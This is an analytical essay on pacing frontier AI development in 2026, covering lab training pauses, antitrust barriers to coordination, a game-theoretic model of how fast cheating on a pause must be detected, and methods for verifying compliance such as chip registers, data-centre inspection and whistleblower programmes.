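*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the 2025 paper that proposes four institutions for governing frontier AI, presents a more optimistic view of monitoring. One reason it gives is that jumps at the frontier come only every one to two years, so inspectors could study each new model at length and a cheater would have few chances to get ahead.

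The 2026 record is very different. Anthropic and OpenAI alone released Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, Fable 5 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, or about one model every five weeks. Some of these were small steps, but they added up quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 155.0 on Epoch AI's index, and Fable 5.2 scored 174. Epoch AI's refitting may account for a few of those 19 points, but the gain is still more than twice the 6.6-point jump OpenAI made in 2024 with its first reasoning models.

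The paper's argument is more plausible if a jump means a new generation of pre-training, which takes a huge cluster and months of preparation. OpenAI's perplexity figures stayed flat for a long time after GPT-4. But companies made large gains in that period through post-training and reasoning, and an inspector who waited for the next giant training run would have missed them. Pre-training then improved a lot in under a year, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's next internal model is better still.

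Frequent releases help monitors by revealing more often what a company can do. If a company that normally releases a model every ten weeks releases nothing for six months, outsiders will notice. They would still have to find out whether it had slowed down, run into technical trouble or withheld its best model.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

Two companies offer a small test case for this problem. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, as Eadicicco reported.

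Outsiders could check the pause on general release, because a new product would publicly break it. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so a month or two without a successor would have looked normal even without a pause. The pre-training delay can't be seen in release data. At the usual rate, six weeks of progress adds 1.6 index points, too little to measure reliably even after the model comes out. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The public also has only the company's statement that it has moved dozens of engineers to safety work and is moving more than 100 other employees.

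Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind.

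The same day, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its own most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests.

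The release record contains two faint signs of this. OpenAI's flagship went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, and the gap between those releases was about 75 days, up from 56 between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. A short pause could explain the extra 19 days, but so could a failed training run or a chip shortage. OpenAI complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, and its rivals could have said the same about OpenAI.

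### The antitrust problem

Each of these companies acted alone, and US antitrust law gives them a reason to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement that does nothing but limit output much like price fixing, and usually rule it illegal without considering whether it had any benefits. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to release fewer models, a customer could sue for three times its losses, and the Justice Department could bring criminal charges.

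A safety motive might not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. According to a Lawfare essay on Anthropic's June offer, a coordinated pause raises the antitrust problem most acutely, and even the perception of legal risk discourages labs from working together on safety.

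Some of the six rules carry less legal risk than others. Courts would probably weigh the benefits of a common testing standard against its effect on competition, as they do for technical standards in other industries. Unfortunately, the rule outsiders can check most easily, a minimum gap between releases, looks much more like a limit on output.

There are several ways round the problem, none of them quick and complete:

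- Congress could set the pace itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It could also pass an exemption, and one of the bills now before it contains an antitrust waiver for safety coordination.
- The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for the first reporting rule, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would work.
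- The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter that it does not intend to sue. The letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.
- Companies can jointly ask the government for rules, as their employees did in July. The law protects joint lobbying even when the rules would reduce competition.
- A company can slow down by itself and hope that others follow. It needs to be careful about offering to do so if its rivals do, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as illegal even when nobody accepted.

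The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary, so it cannot change antitrust law, and its four layers of controls include no limit on pace. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Defense Production Act looks like the best route for a narrow agreement because it needs no new statute, but a president would have to be willing to use it.

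### The case against pacing

President Trump has so far rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times newspaper described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Opponents conclude that China would use a US slowdown to catch up.

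Amodei accepts part of this. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He wants tighter export controls on chips and stronger measures against distillation while American companies slow down. But he thinks the United States has some room to spare. He puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger, especially if it is measured by China's ability to advance the frontier rather than copy it.

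The China objection is strong against a long American pause but weak against a delay of weeks. Its strength also depends on the rule. If Chinese labs gain part of their ability by distilling released models, holding back releases slows them too, but delaying training while still selling the best existing model does not. A refusal today may not be permanent. Since Trump's comments, the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which they could build on, though it is far from a pacing agreement.

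Another objection is that delay leads to avoidable deaths and financial losses. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that about 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

As a rough calculation, suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. A one-year delay would give up 2 percent of the benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. Amodei argues that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study models capable of deception and cyberattacks. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of that time were too weak to learn much from. Someone who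 doubts that alignment researchers would use the time well, or who thinks the risk was tiny to begin with, should reject the delay.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more personal complaint about incumbents. Karpf agrees that the present race for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but points out that the man proposing to slow it runs Anthropic, the company that is winning. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

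Whether incumbents would gain depends on the rule. A capability cap binds the leader first and lets everyone else catch up, so it would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than their rivals. Expensive compulsory tests would hurt the rivals more. A pause on general release that still allowed sales to selected partners would also favor the leaders, who could keep their largest customers. Karpf's worry is a good reason for governments to choose the rule and for independent evaluators to check it, but it doesn't justify having no rule, because the companies already set the pace among themselves by racing.

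## How much warning a pacing agreement needs

A country that joins a pacing agreement has to learn about cheating while it can still respond. The response window runs from the start of a secret advance until the other side can no longer counter it. If a secret advance becomes decisive after nine months and inspectors discover it after eight, the other government has one month to restart its own research.

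In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates this window for two rival countries that have agreed to pause. Gan uses the calculation to test agreements like the one in Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan finds that the window shrinks even if both countries keep their promises, because they go on installing chips during the pause, and a country that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power to use.

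### How a follower catches up

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. Compute grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(gt)

Here t is the time in months, K₀ is the stock of compute at the start, and g is (ln 2)/6, so the stock doubles every six months. The leader's capability, F, improves at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

- F runs from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it outperforms human scientists in every field.
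- φ(F) is the productivity of research. It rises tenfold between those two points, because better models help more with research.
- x is the share of compute that goes into capability research.
- ε is 0.5 in Gan's example, so four times as much research compute only doubles the pace.

A leader that spends half its compute on research gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. During a pause, x is zero, so F stops rising, but K keeps rising.

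The follower's capability, F_B, improves in two ways:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

One term in the follower's progress is its own research, which speeds up as it gets more chips and better models. The other is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, and Gan puts δ at 10.6 percent. At the start, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress.

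If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, and covers the last stretch mostly through its own slow research. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up. A simpler version of the model, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, gives the catch-up time as

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. With u at 3.9 and δ at 13.3 percent a month, T is 1.59 / 0.133, or 12 months.

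If the follower keeps the agreement for two years and then starts cheating, it needs only 5.74 months to close the same gap. A monitor who looked only at the two countries' best models would see no change in those two years.

### What it costs to deter cheating

Each country also has to prefer the agreement to cheating. Gan gives every outcome a value, the same for both countries:

| What happens | Value to the country |
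|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Monitoring changes this by giving the cheater a chance of getting caught. If monitors make m findings a month on average, the chance that they catch a cheater within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater who gets caught in time ends up in a race, worth 1.0. Cheating stops paying when

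m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither country will accept a loss larger than its gain from cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The highest m they will accept is therefore 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month.

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

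| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter it | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but only on terms that neither country would accept. Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

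The result depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, and cooperation holds until month 31.8. Gan's example is a 36-month pause, and a country that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need 13.79 months, which is more than they have on the first day, so no agreement starts. Slow government responses also shorten cooperation, which holds only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its research.

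This is a low standard of deterrence. At the minimum level of monitoring, monitors catch only 32 percent of cheaters in time, and the threat works because being caught does a cheater enough harm. Governments that fear a rival's breakthrough would probably want better odds. To catch 90 percent of cheaters within 12 months, monitors would need 0.192 findings a month, about three and a half times the most either country would pay for in Gan's example.

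### Assumptions and equal rivals

Gan acknowledges that the values in the game are not based on evidence. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement, though the lag fits most independent estimates for China. Gan also fixes the leader's opportunity to cheat at 12 months. If that opportunity shrinks too, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

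Gan assumes that falling behind the rival at all is a strategic loss. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first. If only the final winner matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping.

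Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast. The conclusion that the window shrinks is much safer, because it follows from growing compute and holds in every variation Gan tries. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the agreement stopped compute from growing, the window would stop shrinking, so negotiators have a good reason to limit new chips as well as research. They could also require both sides to do the same safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable and, in the example, extends it to month 25.5.

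A pacing agreement is harder to keep when the follower has as much compute as the leader. If such a follower relies on its own research, it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so an agreement could start only if monitoring became cheaper.

If the two sides are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. Whether cooperation lasts then depends on how large a lead has to be to be decisive. Cooperation holds until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires 12 months of full-speed progress, but it never starts if six months is enough.

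An agreement among American companies, whose models are close in capability, looks more like the case of equals. But these companies have an advantage over rival countries, because a court can punish a company that cheats. For that reason, the think tank IFP considers domestic enforcement feasible without new technology.

### How much warning releases would give

Suppose the follower starts cheating in month 24, when the window is 5.74 months. If it improves by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the recent public rate, it needs about 2.6 months to gain three points, which is roughly the index's margin of error. If it then waits 42 days to announce the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, outsiders see a suspicious score about four months after the cheating began. The other government then has less than two months to confirm the result, decide what to do and restart its own research.

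That would just about work, but only against a cheater who releases the model. Releasing a better model during a pause would reveal the violation, so a government with a secret advance would keep the model internal, and release data would give no warning. Scher (2026) likewise concludes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that testing models for unexplained gains cannot work when development is entirely secret. Release monitoring alone is therefore not fast enough to protect a pause.

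Regular inspection could be fast enough, but only at sites the inspectors know about. If they visited every three months and had a 50 percent chance of finding a violation each time, a cheater with a 5.74-month window would usually face two visits. Two visits would give inspectors a 75 percent chance of catching the cheater in time.

### Chips and data centres

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting declared data centres immediately. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. They would not need to read any code, so a company would reveal little beyond where its chips are and how many it has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as "currently deployable", but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide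 continuous monitoring.

Plan A would also require chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips to register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* presents this as ordinary product regulation, like the rules for eggs or milk. Tracking new chips is fairly practical because few companies make advanced chips or the equipment for producing them.

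Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located the buildings for only 15 percent. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, but roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, because such sites need large and unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. If the owner hides the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection.

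At 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second. A training run at that rate would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in three days, the EU's threshold in a month and the American states' threshold in less than ten months. Research needs far less computing power, and Scher cites an estimate that developers could have used fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models.

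### Checks on training runs

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what its chips are doing. One method, compute accounting, works like a financial audit:

1. The operator keeps a record of every job.
2. Inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and check that the results match.
3. Power meters or other sensors show how much computing the site did in total.
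4. If the verified jobs account for nearly all of it, too little remains for a secret training run.

The last step must be very precise. A site with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verified 95 percent of those chip-hours, the remaining 5 percent would still be enough for a run of about 10^24 FLOP.

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but training a large model across many groups would be inefficient. This requires only small changes to existing technology and no access to code.

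Most other technical tools are further off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent layers of verification. Three use security features inside chips, taps on the network between them, or sensors for measurements such as power use. The researchers expect that a determined state could get around all three until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think one kind of secure add-on device could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years, but that the great majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a somewhat more hopeful estimate, that verifying rules on data-centre AI could be possible within a few years, given serious effort, special hardware and a mutually verified data centre.

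Engineers have begun small trials of verification tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the hardware firm's pilot, which checks computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its failures and successes. These tools should answer a narrow question, such as whether a site is training a model, without exposing the weights or data.

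### Interviews, whistleblowers and limits on research

Baker and colleagues' other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They need no new technology, and whistleblower programmes are close to ready. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility.

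These methods cost little and expose few secrets if staff report only violations. Their reliability is hard to predict, because it depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. Automated research makes them less reliable, because a project that once needed hundreds of researchers might need only a few people and a lot of chips, leaving fewer potential informants.

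An agreement that restricted research itself would need still closer supervision. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including:

- full-time auditors, like the inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator has stationed at power plants since 1978
- registration of research plans before work begins
- signed statements from several employees that no banned research is under way
- AI systems that read a company's code and report only suspected violations

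Governments could introduce auditors and signed statements fairly quickly. Automated code review is less ready, since inspectors would have to make sure the reviewing system was given all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Scher also warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

Reviewing the code for large training runs would make secret research less useful. A cheater could develop a new method on a small hidden cluster, but would probably want a large, monitored cluster to train a full-size model. Inspectors reviewing the code for that run could notice the undeclared method.

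### Inspectors throughout a company

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that governments need none of the new technology. They propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's frontier companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, with AI agents helping them search. They could also question employees and walk around the data centres, but could not change anything.

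Many companies already record experiments and employees' activity, so Choussat and Khoja think companies would mostly just need to give inspectors read-only access. With that access, inspectors could check detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems start training runs or a limit on how much post-training may improve a model. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have something like this access, but they work for a non-profit that the company invited, and a company would find it much harder to accept inspectors from a rival government.

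| Method | Ready now? | Main cost | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and data-centre inspection | Yes, for declared sites | Inspectors' time; record-keeping by makers and buyers | Number and location of chips |
| Technical checks on training runs | Mostly not for years | Research, then new equipment in data centres | Very few, if the tools work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Rewards and protection for informants | Few, if reports cover only violations |
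| Limits on research | Partly | Constant review; delays to permitted research | Research plans and some code |
| Whole-lab inspection | Yes, if governments agree | Permanent inspectors in every frontier company | Almost everything |

### Whether to wait for better tools

IFP's August report is more cautious than Choussat and Khoja. It calls the technical tools immature and says barely 50 people worldwide work on them, even on optimistic measures. A reliable international deal today would probably require large-scale inspections or the shutdown of data centres. IFP fears that without better tools, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing", because governments could not ban dangerous work while allowing the rest. It wants the US government and industry to fund prototypes, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre. Until these exist, it expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking.

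Both sides accept that governments could use intrusive human inspection now, but they disagree about whether the United States and China would tolerate it.

Choussat and Khoja say the exposure would change little, since employees move between companies and foreign spies can probably steal the secrets anyway. This is plausible for some research ideas, but giving a rival permanent access to a company's code and messages would expose far more than today's leaks do. The access would also shorten the response window by speeding up diffusion. In the simple version of Gan's model, doubling the rate of diffusion cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2. This is a slightly larger cut than a year of compute growth produces in the full model. Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, not this loss of security.

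Whole-lab inspection also depends on knowing where the labs are. Choussat and Khoja propose finding hidden projects by auditing chip suppliers' production and sales records, then checking satellite images and electricity use. That should work well for new chips and large sites, but much less well for a few thousand older chips in an ordinary building.

On balance, Choussat and Khoja are right that governments can start before their tools are perfect. But chip registers, data-centre inspections and whistleblower protection are a better start than whole-lab inspection, because they are available now and reveal much less. More intrusive inspection makes sense if governments come to fear a secret advance more than the loss of trade secrets. Better tools could later replace some of that inspection.

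Even these first steps require a willing partner. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, says that the available methods vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries accept will take more research and testing. Official talks are at an earlier stage. The US-China hotline for AI incidents was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two governments also planned to discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems.

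### Using releases to check declarations

Within a fuller monitoring system, releases provide an easy check on what companies declare. Suppose a company reports a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but its new model performs like models trained with 10^25. The company may have hidden some of the compute or found a much better method. Ho and colleagues' uncertain estimate is that a year of improvement in methods has the same effect as using six times the compute. At that rate, the tenfold difference equals about 15 months of research progress.

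If the agreement limited only compute, the company could attribute a model's unexpected capabilities to unusually productive researchers, and outsiders could not easily disprove it. If it also limited research, those capabilities would point to a breach whether they came from more compute or more productive research. Scher uses this argument to support testing models when inspectors have little access to the companies.

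A surprising score wouldn't prove cheating, because a better harness, for example, can raise a model's score without new training. The sensible response is to inspect the company's records and rerun part of the declared training. Inspectors could do this sooner if the agreement gave them access to models before release.

Release data would also help negotiators decide whether an agreement could work. In Gan's example, a follower with half the leader's compute that learned nothing from the leader would have to start at least 7.3 months behind for an agreement to work. With a quarter of the compute, 4.9 months would be enough. Independent tests of released models are the best public evidence of that lag, and they don't require the other government's permission. Intelligence agencies would still have to estimate how far ahead any unreleased models are.
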